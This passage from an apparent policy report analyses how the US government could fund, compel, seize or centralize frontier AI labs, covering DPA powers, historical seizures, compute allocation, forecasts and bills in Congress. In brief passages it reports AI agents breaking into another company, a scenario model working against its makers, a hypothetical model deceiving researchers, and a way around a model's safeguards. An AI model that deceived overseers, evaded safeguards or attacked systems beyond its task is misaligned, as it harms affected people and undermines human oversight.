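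A government with strong supervisory powers may therefore need ownership less. The comparison can't prove this, because the seven cases differ in too many ways and only two have leading labs to control. Chinese labs also have state investors, so Beijing evidently sees some value in owning shares even when it has strong supervisory powers. These investments may mainly pay for chips and tie labs to state-owned customers.

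If the idea is right, American courts and legislators affect the odds of public ownership more than the labs' need for money does. A licensing law, or a ruling upholding export orders like the one of June 12, would give officials less reason to want a lab's shares. If a court struck those orders down and Congress passed nothing, an administration frightened by a new model would have fewer options short of taking over the lab that built it.

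## How far a government could go, up to a single national project

An administration that wanted to take over an American lab would almost certainly need Congress to authorize it. The laws in force in early December 2026 let a president pay for things that AI needs and put the government's orders ahead of other customers'. In an emergency involving a foreign threat, the president can also freeze some transactions.

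### Money and priority under the Defense Production Act

The mildest of these powers is Title III of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets the president offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand supplies needed for national defense. Purchases and subsidies totaling more than $50 million for one shortage normally need an act of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). In 2025 Congress set aside $1 billion, which the Trump administration has used mainly for fossil fuels and the grid. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes up to $425 million for 13 coal plants, up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia, and $42 million for a gas pipeline.

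This money helps data centers only indirectly, and the whole $1 billion would pay for less than 3% of a one-gigawatt site. The Defense Department has asked for $30.4 billion in DPA funding for 2027, but at least $18.8 billion of that is for chemicals, minerals and munitions.

Title I is more forceful. Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the president can make a company accept a defense order and fill it before its other orders. He can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) treats these as very different powers. Agencies routinely use the priority power, and with AI the government would get the same model as other customers, only sooner. They have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when the government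 rationed aluminum and copper.

How far Title I reaches depends on what officials order. If they ordered the existing Claude without Anthropic's contractual limits, they could argue that this was the same product on different terms, and Anthropic could reply that it sells no such product. Rozenshtein thinks the government has a slightly stronger case because the allocation power is broad. An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product, and Commerce Department rules normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. Such an order would also raise the unsettled question of whether the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about how its model behaves.

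Disobeying a Defense Production Act order is a crime, so a lab would probably comply under protest and, within days, ask a judge to block the order. Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened Anthropic with such an order but never issued one. He may not have needed a strong legal case, since the threat alone could have changed the company's mind, though it didn't.

The priority power does not cover "contracts of employment". This exception matters for AI because officials who can order a lab to deliver a model still can't order its researchers to keep working there.

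Most of the DPA was also about to expire. A stopgap funding law had extended it only from September 30 to December 11, 2026, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. Congress has let the act lapse before, for ten months in 1990–91 and again in the fall of 2025. A House bill, which a committee approved 41 to 0, would renew the act until 2031 but allow Title I orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That limit would be fairly loose, because the president declares national emergencies himself.

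### Emergency powers and seizure

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a threat from abroad can block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. He could freeze a Gulf fund's shares in a lab, for example, or stop a lab from selling to customers in a particular country. But freezing an asset does not transfer it to the government, and the act gives him no power to make an American company work for the state. In early 2026 the Supreme Court struck down most of the tariffs that Trump had imposed under the act, which suggests that judges would resist a very broad reading.

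The Communications Act gives the president a less familiar power that might reach further. Once he proclaims a war or a threat of war, he can close facilities for wire communication or put a federal agency in control of them, if the government compensates the owners. Congress had telephone and telegraph lines in mind, and no court has decided whether the power covers data centers.

The government's takeover of the railroads in the First World War shows what a president can do with clear permission from Congress. A 1916 law let him take control of transportation in wartime. After the United States entered the war, the railroads tried to coordinate traffic themselves, but laws against pooling their business hindered them. By December 1917, loaded freight cars were clogging the eastern ports. President Woodrow Wilson took control on December 28. His administration ran the lines as one network,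 shared equipment between companies, and raised both wages and freight rates.

The railroads' shareholders kept their shares. In March 1918 Congress promised each company a yearly payment equal to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917, and it required the government to return the lines within 21 months of the peace. The owners got them back on March 1, 1920, after the government had lost more than $1 billion. The railroads' payment formula would give Anthropic little or nothing, because it was losing money until 2026. Its owners would surely ask a court for a payment based on what investors thought the company was worth.

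In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills without a law authorizing it. The order came hours before a strike that Truman feared would cut off supplies to the army. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from the Constitution or from an act of Congress, and he found no basis for the seizure in either. The Defense Production Act did contain a power to requisition property at the time, but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions.

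Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case. Jackson thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its wishes. Truman was in the weakest position, because in 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize companies to stop strikes and decided against it.

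A president who seized an AI lab today might be in much the same position. Congress let the DPA's requisition power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and a court could take that as a sign that Congress did not want presidents to have that power. A section of the 1948 Selective Service Act still lets the president take over a plant that refuses a compulsory order for military goods, but a model running on rented servers may not count as a plant or a military good.

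Two proposals in Congress have mentioned nationalization by name. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to an Energy Department testing program, and fine them at least $1 million for each day they deployed one without doing so. The department would also give Congress options for dealing with superintelligence, including "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The Cairo Review quotes the same phrase from a more recent draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn.

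Neither proposal has become law, and this wording would not let anyone seize a lab. The Cairo Review describes the Blackburn draft as an early sign of contingency planning, which seems right. A written plan could still matter in a crisis, because Congress sometimes passes major laws within days of a shock and tends to use whatever text is ready.

### What the government would get

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for property it takes, which usually means market value. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property, so the government would probably have to pay even if it took only a model's weights. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $380 billion in February 2026. By November it was $1.5 trillion, so waiting nine months would have almost quadrupled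 the price of taking the company. Taking OpenAI as well, at its July valuation, would bring the total to about $2.35 trillion, nearly half of what the federal government collects in a year.

Many employees own shares in their lab. If the government paid the market price for those shares, it would make its most important new staff rich just when it most needed them to stay.

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent several years on the technical side of a frontier lab, presents the departure of researchers as the main danger. The essay follows an imaginary lab through escalating government demands. The government first gets an existing model, which falls behind the frontier within a quarter. It then asks for the newest one, which refuses some military work. After a legal fight, the lab has to retrain the model. Retraining takes twice as long as usual because people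 have stopped working late and started writing memos to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers leave and investors become nervous. The government rescues the company in return for board seats and ends up controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

The essay's best argument is that much of what makes a lab good is known only to its employees. Nobody has a reliable recipe for a frontier model, so a lab depends on a few people's judgment about which experiments to trust. Meta hired top researchers from its rivals for tens of millions of dollars each, and jhallard notes that the company still had not caught up by early 2026. A government that had a lab's weights, code and building might do no better than Meta.

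Another part of the scenario looks weaker after the events of 2026. jhallard expected the threat of a takeover alone to frighten investors throughout the industry. But Hegseth threatened Anthropic in February, the Commerce Department made it shut down two models in June, and by November investors valued it at four times as much. They may have thought a takeover was unlikely, so this is weak evidence of how they would react to a real one.

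jhallard also concedes that researchers' bargaining power may not last. A lab that needs 200 irreplaceable people breaks under pressure, while one where 15 executives oversee largely automated research looks more like an ordinary defense contractor. If so, a patient government could gain control later at a much lower cost. It would have to put up with private control during exactly the years when models were becoming most powerful, which an alarmed government might refuse to do.

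Open-weight models are about three months behind the frontier, so seized weights that nobody could improve would soon be little better than those anyone can download.

Even if the government seized the labs, it would still depend on other companies, because it would inherit the labs' leases and compute contracts. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and has its headquarters in London, where an American seizure order would not apply.

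### Excluding rivals by controlling compute

Because the labs depend on other firms' chips, a government might be able to stop private training runs without seizing a lab. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the DPA might make this possible. The government would order enough computing from the cloud companies to supply its own project, and the companies would have to fill those orders before serving private labs. The labs would keep their staff, weights and shareholders, but they would have nowhere to train a new frontier model. She describes this as a de facto ban that could produce much the same result as nationalization.

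The law is less clear than this account suggests, and Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that lawyers disagree. The phrase she quotes, about controlling the distribution of supplies "in the marketplace", comes from a part of the act that deals with energy. A president would have to rely on the general allocation power instead. To control the civilian market for a material such as chips, he would have to find that it was scarce and essential to defense, and that the government could not otherwise get enough without causing hardship. A court might also conclude that Congress never meant a purchasing law to let a president close down an industry.

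Buying compute would cost far less than buying the labs. Anthropic and OpenAI together were spending roughly $90 billion a year on compute in 2026, about 4% of what the two companies were worth. The government might not owe anything to the labs it displaced. In a 1923 case, *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States*, the government had ordered a steel company's entire output during the First World War, so a customer lost a valuable contract. The Supreme Court held that the government had not taken the customer's property and did not have to pay for the loss.

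This would work best against labs that rent their compute. Google designs its own chips and owns many of its data centers, so the government would have to commandeer its facilities directly, and Google would have a much stronger claim to compensation.

Any such plan would need the cloud companies, which already have some influence over what happens to models. The Cairo Review cites reports that Amazon's cloud division alerted officials in June to a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. It predicts that control over releases will depend on labs, cloud companies and the government together.

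### Designs for a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a government project safer if it happens, though she does not argue for one. Much of her answer concerns getting bad news to the people in charge. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list drawn up in advance. For emergencies, she points to CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, it cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

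Her project would also have a team to estimate the chance of catastrophe before each new stage, separate from the people responsible for reducing it. Another group would develop ways to verify an international agreement, in case the project's leaders decided that racing was too dangerous. The board would limit how much research AI systems could do without human approval. These are sensible precautions, but most would work equally well inside a private lab.

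Belfield's joint project with American allies would also include private companies. The partners would begin with a pilot project and invest more if it went well. They would then bring in the remaining frontier projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. He thinks this would be more legitimate and harder to misuse than a project run by one government or company.

Belfield's case rested partly on cost. In 2024 he expected the largest training runs of 2030 might need five gigawatts and hundreds of billions of dollars, which only the richest companies and states could afford. Private developers are now planning twice that much power at Portsmouth alone, so cost gives them little reason to join. The hardest stage would be bringing in the remaining projects, because a lab that is doing well on its own would have to give up its independence. The main inducement he proposes is access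 to advanced chips, which American labs already have.

An allied project would also need a way to make decisions. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has looked at Intelsat, the satellite organization that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. Intelsat treated satellites as commercial infrastructure and weighted its members' votes by their shares. The United States began with about 61% but still needed some partners' support for major decisions. A similar rule might suit an AI project, since the United States would be unlikely to join one it couldn't lead, and its allies would want some protection against being ignored. Each additional country would also add people to vet and places where a spy could steal the weights.

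The closest thing the United States has to a national AI project is much narrower. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, directing the Energy Department to connect its 17 national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data. Researchers would use the platform to train scientific models and build agents that test ideas and automate experiments, in areas such as fusion, materials and biotechnology. The next month, the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

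The Genesis Mission relies on the private labs and doesn't try to replace them. It is also too small to challenge them. The largest computer the Energy Department had announced by the end of 2025, Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory, would have 100,000 Nvidia chips. At two kilowatts each, they would draw about 200 megawatts, one-fiftieth of Portsmouth's planned capacity. Still, the program gives the government secure sites for large AI systems and staff who know how to run them, so a future administration would not have to start from nothing.

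### Would one project be safer than several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the fullest analysis of what would change if a single project replaced the competing labs. Forethought finds it very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad overall, but guesses that centralizing would be bad because it would concentrate power.

The clearest advantage of a single project is that it would end the race among American labs. Its effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling chips and researchers could extend the American lead, which would leave more time for caution. But bureaucracy could slow the project down, and China might respond by speeding up. Labs also sometimes compete to look safer than one another, and a single project would end that competition too.

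The effect on security is also unclear. A single project would have fewer copies of the weights to guard, and the government could vet everyone who had access to them. But it would also be a more attractive target, and a rival that saw the United States concentrate its frontier development in one program might attack it earlier and harder.

Supporters of centralization replied that the analysis had missed part of the danger. One compared building an advanced AI system to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are disastrous. If each of five projects has an independent 5% chance of building a disastrous system, the chance that at least one does so is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵), compared with 5% for a single project.

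The size of that gap depends on how independent the labs' risks are. If the labs all use similar methods, they will tend to fail or succeed together, and five projects may be little riskier than one. The comparison also assumes that the single project would be as careful as an average lab. If it raced China and became five times as likely to fail, the advantage would be gone. Good results can also spread. One of Forethought's defenders pointed out that a single responsible lab could find a method for controlling advanced AI and share it, or produce evidence of danger that convinced everyone else.

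Another reply was that if researchers in a single project saw a model deceiving them, they could stop and study it for months without losing customers to a competitor. This seems to be the strongest argument for centralization. A licensing system could also impose a pause, but most of the technical talent would stay in the labs, and a regulator might not recognize a warning sign like this or know what to do about it.

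A single project could also waste its advantages through bad management. When several companies try different methods, customers and investors soon learn which ones work. A government with only one project has nothing to compare it with, and may choose the project's leaders for political reasons.

The argument about power is harder to answer. Whoever controlled the only project would have the best models, and everyone else would have weaker ones. If those models also did most of the research, a few officials might not need a large staff, whose refusal to cooperate is one of the ordinary obstacles to abuse. Competition between labs can also fail to prevent this, since one lab might pull far ahead. But a separate company can at least refuse the government, as Anthropic did. Forethought's guess seems reasonable as long as rules that apply to several labs remain possible.

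### Which pressures lead where

| Step | Pressure that could justify it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| DPA support | Shortage of capital or electricity | Money for supplies that private buyers won't fund in time |
| Priority orders | Military reliance, scarce equipment | Faster delivery of existing products |
| Emergency freeze | Hostile foreign investors or customers | A way to cut foreigners off from a lab |
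| Allocation of compute | Safety risk, rivalry with China | Power to stop private training runs |
| Temporary control of one lab | An immediate danger that the lab can't contain | Custody of the weights and command of the staff |
| Single project | Rivalry and safety risk together | Pooled resources and one decision about when to pause |

The shortage of capital and electricity gives a government little reason to go beyond the first two steps. A lab that can't pay for chips needs a loan, and a data center without power needs transformers. A single national project would need just as many chips and transformers, and taxpayers would have to pay for them.

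When a military relies on a company's technology, the government usually goes no further than contracts and priority orders. Even if one lab moved far ahead and refused the government's terms, officials would need access to that lab's model, not ownership of all its competitors.

Fear of market concentration is a reason to avoid a single project. A government that created one because it worried about depending on one powerful company would replace that company with one powerful agency, which customers could not leave and regulators would find harder to sue.

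Safety risk and rivalry with China can each lead a government to take a larger part in AI development, but neither alone is enough to justify a single national project. Officials who worried only about safety could require every American lab to pause, and officials who worried only about China could pay for better security and let the companies keep competing. A single project makes most sense to a government that thinks the labs are moving too fast to be safe, but also that slowing down would risk falling behind China. It would hope to gain time by combining the labs' resources, then use some of that time to proceed more carefully. That would work only if the merger made American AI development faster, and the main reason to doubt that it would is the likely loss of researchers.

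## When governments might act

A government can become more involved in frontier AI long before it compels any lab to obey, and it can compel labs without owning one. Forecasts often give a single date for involvement, control and ownership. In the United States, involvement was already rising by 2025. Control becomes binding when a lab would break the law by refusing to cooperate. Anthropic was under binding control for 18 days in June 2026, but by early December Congress had passed no general rule for frontier models, and the government owned no part of any frontier lab.

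These changes could come in a different order. A lab could agree to donate a 5% stake while a licensing law was still years away. Someone who predicts that the government will "step in" by 2028 could easily be right about testing but wrong about ownership.

### Four triggers and their signs

The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push the US government toward running classified work inside the labs or becoming more deeply involved. The table pairs each development with a sign that people outside the government could observe.

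| Trigger | Observable sign | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A lab declares that its model has passed a danger threshold | Happened for hacking, close for automated research |
| Loss of visibility | Officials admit that they learned of a major training run or model too late | No known case, though labs have reported incidents late |
| Military dependence | The Pentagon keeps a supplier it wants to drop because it has no substitute | It replaced most of Claude in about six months |
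| Geopolitical shock | A Chinese model leads independent tests, or China turns out to have a large hidden supply of chips | Best Chinese open-weight model about three months behind |

Advances in AI capability may be the next trigger for government action. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had spent months inside the company studying this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that work done by AI probably accounted for most of the speedup.

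Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold of roughly doubling the pace. She may be right, but METR's range for the speedup is 1.3 to 3 times, and the low end would fall well short. Officials would give more weight to a declaration from Anthropic than to an outsider's assessment.

Research of this kind also makes it harder for officials to keep track of what a lab is doing. The June 2026 order offers the government access to a model before the lab shares it with trusted partners, but a lab that kept its best model for its own researchers might never reach that point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much can stay hidden even when a lab cooperates. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence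 could help other developers go faster. METR's staff had seen it, but nobody else outside the company can check their reasoning unless Anthropic shows them the evidence. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill from the Office of Rep. Whitesides and its partners, would direct the government's testing center to track how far AI systems can develop their successors.

The Cairo Review counts "a major offshore compute loophole" as a possible geopolitical shock, and Congress was looking into something similar in December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that members of both parties questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about whether the company's chips had reached China through a firm called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion. So far lawmakers have directed their anger at Nvidia and talked about subpoenaing its board. A shock from China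 can therefore lead to tighter export enforcement without government intervention in the labs.

### Forecasts with dates

In his 2024 essays, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the mood in Washington would turn somber around 2026 or 2027, and that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner was broadly right about how the mood would change. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, most visible among Trump officials who had spent months dismissing the security risks of AI. The government project he forecast is not due yet, and whether the forecast comes true will depend on how the project is defined. If it includes labs that merely work as Pentagon contractors, as Aschenbrenner allowed, OpenAI's classified contracts already come close, and the forecast is almost certain to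 come true. A stricter test would be whether, by the end of 2028, officials decide which frontier training runs go ahead. They were not making such decisions in December 2026.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal its model weights. Some officials want to nationalize the company, but the president decides to tighten security instead. In October, a leaked memo reveals that the newest model may be working against its makers, and the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee the project.

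In one of the story's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to keep racing China. In the other, it slows down, and the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the leading rivals' projects and have most of their compute sold to OpenBrain. The government comes to direct the work through a committee and control compute without first buying the company.

The Commerce Department shut down two models in June 2026, 16 months before the fictional committee in *AI 2027* first meets. Several labs were close together at the time, whereas the scenario has one company, OpenBrain, far in front. Mowshowitz thinks the speedup at Anthropic puts the real technology several months ahead of the scenario. If so, the decisions that *AI 2027* places in October 2027 could arrive by the middle of that year. But *AI 2027* is a single detailed story, and each added detail makes the whole less likely to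 come true. Events that match its early chapters are therefore only modest evidence for the later ones.

Cotra and Mowshowitz both warn that a naive extrapolation leads to extremely powerful AI within about a year, by late 2027. The Cairo Review suggested in June 2026 that models able to improve themselves might be less than a year away, though it did not expect a single moment like the first nuclear test. Even if these forecasts about AI are right, a government could fail to notice the advance or respond weakly to it.

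Surveys and prediction markets need the same care. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, commissioned a poll that found voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown, but the poll doesn't indicate when the government might act. A market on "nationalization" would be useful only if its rules specified in advance whether a 5% stake, a compulsory order or a joint committee counted.

### How fast AI and the law move

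METR measures AI progress partly by a model's time horizon, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models.

Most requirements of the SAFE AI Act, the strongest of three proposals in Congress, would take effect 18 months after it passed. If the length of tasks AI models can do kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double five times in that period. If models could do 27-hour tasks when the law passed, they would then be able to do 864-hour tasks, or about five months of full-time work.

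The result depends heavily on which trend continues. In January, METR (2026) gave a doubling time of about 196 days over its whole record and an older estimate of 165 days for models since 2023.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth | From 27 hours to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 5.0 | 32-fold | 864 hours |
| 165 days | 3.3 | 10-fold | about 270 hours |
| 196 days | 2.8 | 7-fold | about 190 hours |

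All three rows are extrapolations. A forecast would need reasons to expect the trend to continue and have to allow for chip shortages, a loss of investment, or a further speedup in AI research. The measurements are also rough. In another January note, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, a gap equal to a year's growth at the fastest rate.

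Models may improve more at some tasks than others even as their time horizons lengthen. METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A 32-fold rise in task length also does not imply a 32-fold rise in danger. A duty to report incidents would be equally useful whether a model's horizon is long or short.

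The comparison is most worrying for detailed rules, such as a list of tests that a model must pass. By the time regulators finished the list, every new model might pass it, or the tests might no longer cover the main danger. Executive action is much faster. The June export directive took effect the day it was issued, and the testing framework took about two months. The Super Intelligence Force, due to finish its work by about February, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. The government can move as fast as the labs by issuing orders like these, but they have weaker legal support and the next president can withdraw them.

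### Three proposals in Congress

Hashim and colleagues compare three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
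|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (D) | Adam Schiff (D) | Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D), Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the labs |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Meeting federal safety standards before internal or public use |
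| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes, if the regulator sets them |

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill from Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, who has not formally joined the new version. The original would allow emergency orders against models that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). A developer could demand a fast hearing, where the commerce secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

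The original bill would also have limited the government by making the bill's emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. That might have ruled out another export directive like the one in June, or at least forced officials to give a different reason for it. A law that makes government control binding can also narrow it, so a lab that fears unexplained orders might prefer the law.

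Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a true license. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The main change would be that labs have to apply for the license.

The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with the loss of visibility. Its sponsors published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Evaluators would test models before a lab used them internally, so a lab could no longer avoid review by keeping a model to itself. The regulator could also cap how fast capabilities grow, or the compute and other inputs that go into them, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against other people.

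In the sponsors' statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes the emergency power to stop a model as "targeted". That power would begin almost immediately, unlike most of the act, so the government could still stop a model during the long delay. But for those 18 months, officials would have neither standards to judge a model against nor a full staff of evaluators to warn them. None of the three proposals would give the government any ownership.

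### What the elections changed

Before the November elections, members of Congress were alarmed about AI and had introduced many bills, but none had become law. Over the summer, 11 AI bills got through committee, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That week, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

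State law was one obstacle. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would have given Washington the power to block models and banned many state rules. Bullock thought the House's main draft, the Great American AI Act, was the best federal framework so far but harmful on balance because it would override state laws. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups asked the Senate for mandatory standards, independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. By December, all three leading proposals left stronger state laws in place.

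The Democrats' victory in both houses makes it easier for members to support strict AI rules. Transformer's analysis found that AI probably decided few votes outside some local contests, but that campaign groups favoring safety rules did well and the industry's groups did badly. Members who support strict rules therefore have less reason to fear AI companies' campaign spending.

President Trump can still veto a bill, and he may find the new proposals harder to accept than the September draft. His administration had wanted to override state laws, and the new proposals would no longer do that in exchange for stricter federal laws. Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three proposals. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to start again.

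If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act at the end of June 2027 and Trump signed it, most of its requirements would take effect at the end of 2028, three weeks before the next president took office. If Trump vetoed it and his successor signed a similar law in early 2029, most of that law's requirements would take effect in mid-2030.

Congress can get more involved sooner, without passing a law. From January, Democratic committee chairs can subpoena test results, emails and incident reports, and call executives to testify. Committees cannot stop a model's release, but the documents they publish could change what the public and other members think is necessary. Members could also attach a few AI provisions to a large bill that the president does not want to veto, such as the annual defense bill.

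### Gradual growth or sudden response

Government involvement may grow gradually. Cheng and Katzke argued in 2024 that a government can get most of what it wants without a takeover. Each step also makes the next one easier, since officials who have tested a model know what else they would like to see.

Although the Cairo Review lays out orderly stages, it argues that control may grow "less through legislation and more through ad hoc crisis response". It warns that the US government may leave labs alone until an emergency forces a rushed and legally doubtful intervention. Several events fit this pattern, including the Fable 5 suspension and the October demand for incident reports. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company, House members introduced a "kill switch" bill to let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models (Baeza Garcia 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill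 unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

In each case the executive branch acted or lawmakers wrote a bill, but Congress enacted no frontier AI law. That may be because the incidents did little damage. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed an airport security law that the president signed within 69 days. The law replaced most private airport screeners with federal employees within a year. The government took over screening, which seemed to have failed, but left the airlines in private hands. After a comparable AI disaster, Congress might likewise have the government take over security at the labs or custody of the weights, and leave the rest of the business to the companies.

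A severe crisis and a government takeover therefore need separate probabilities. As a hypothetical example, if there were a 30% chance of an AI disaster by 2028, and a 10% chance that Washington would respond to one by seizing a lab, the chance of a seizure by that route would be only 3%. A person could expect a disaster and still think nationalization very unlikely.

If gradual measures had already given officials evaluators in the labs and a lawful way to halt a model, officials would probably use those first in a crisis.

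### What could delay action

Divisions within the administration slow any action that needs a settled policy. Trump's advisers disagree about oversight, though Scott Kupor of the Super Intelligence Force told Curi that everyone agrees "we need to win". Officials who share only that goal will find it easier to agree on another voluntary review than on a license. But the same divided administration issued the June directive, so its divisions may not stop it from acting in an emergency.

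AI companies can influence what a law contains as well as when it passes. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been giving to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. A weak law might pass sooner, because the industry and the White House could both accept it. It could then delay a stronger one for years, since members of Congress could say they had dealt with the problem.

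Ideology is a less predictable obstacle. Many Republicans dislike regulation, which makes a licensing law harder to pass, but the Trump administration has readily bought shares in companies. Its dislike of regulation may delay binding rules more than it delays small public shareholdings.

A fall in AI investment could also delay safety rules. Labs with less money would train fewer large models, so dangerous abilities would probably arrive later and Congress would feel less urgency about passing rules. But a steep enough fall could lead to a government rescue, which could bring public ownership forward by years, ahead of the safety rules that were supposed to come first.
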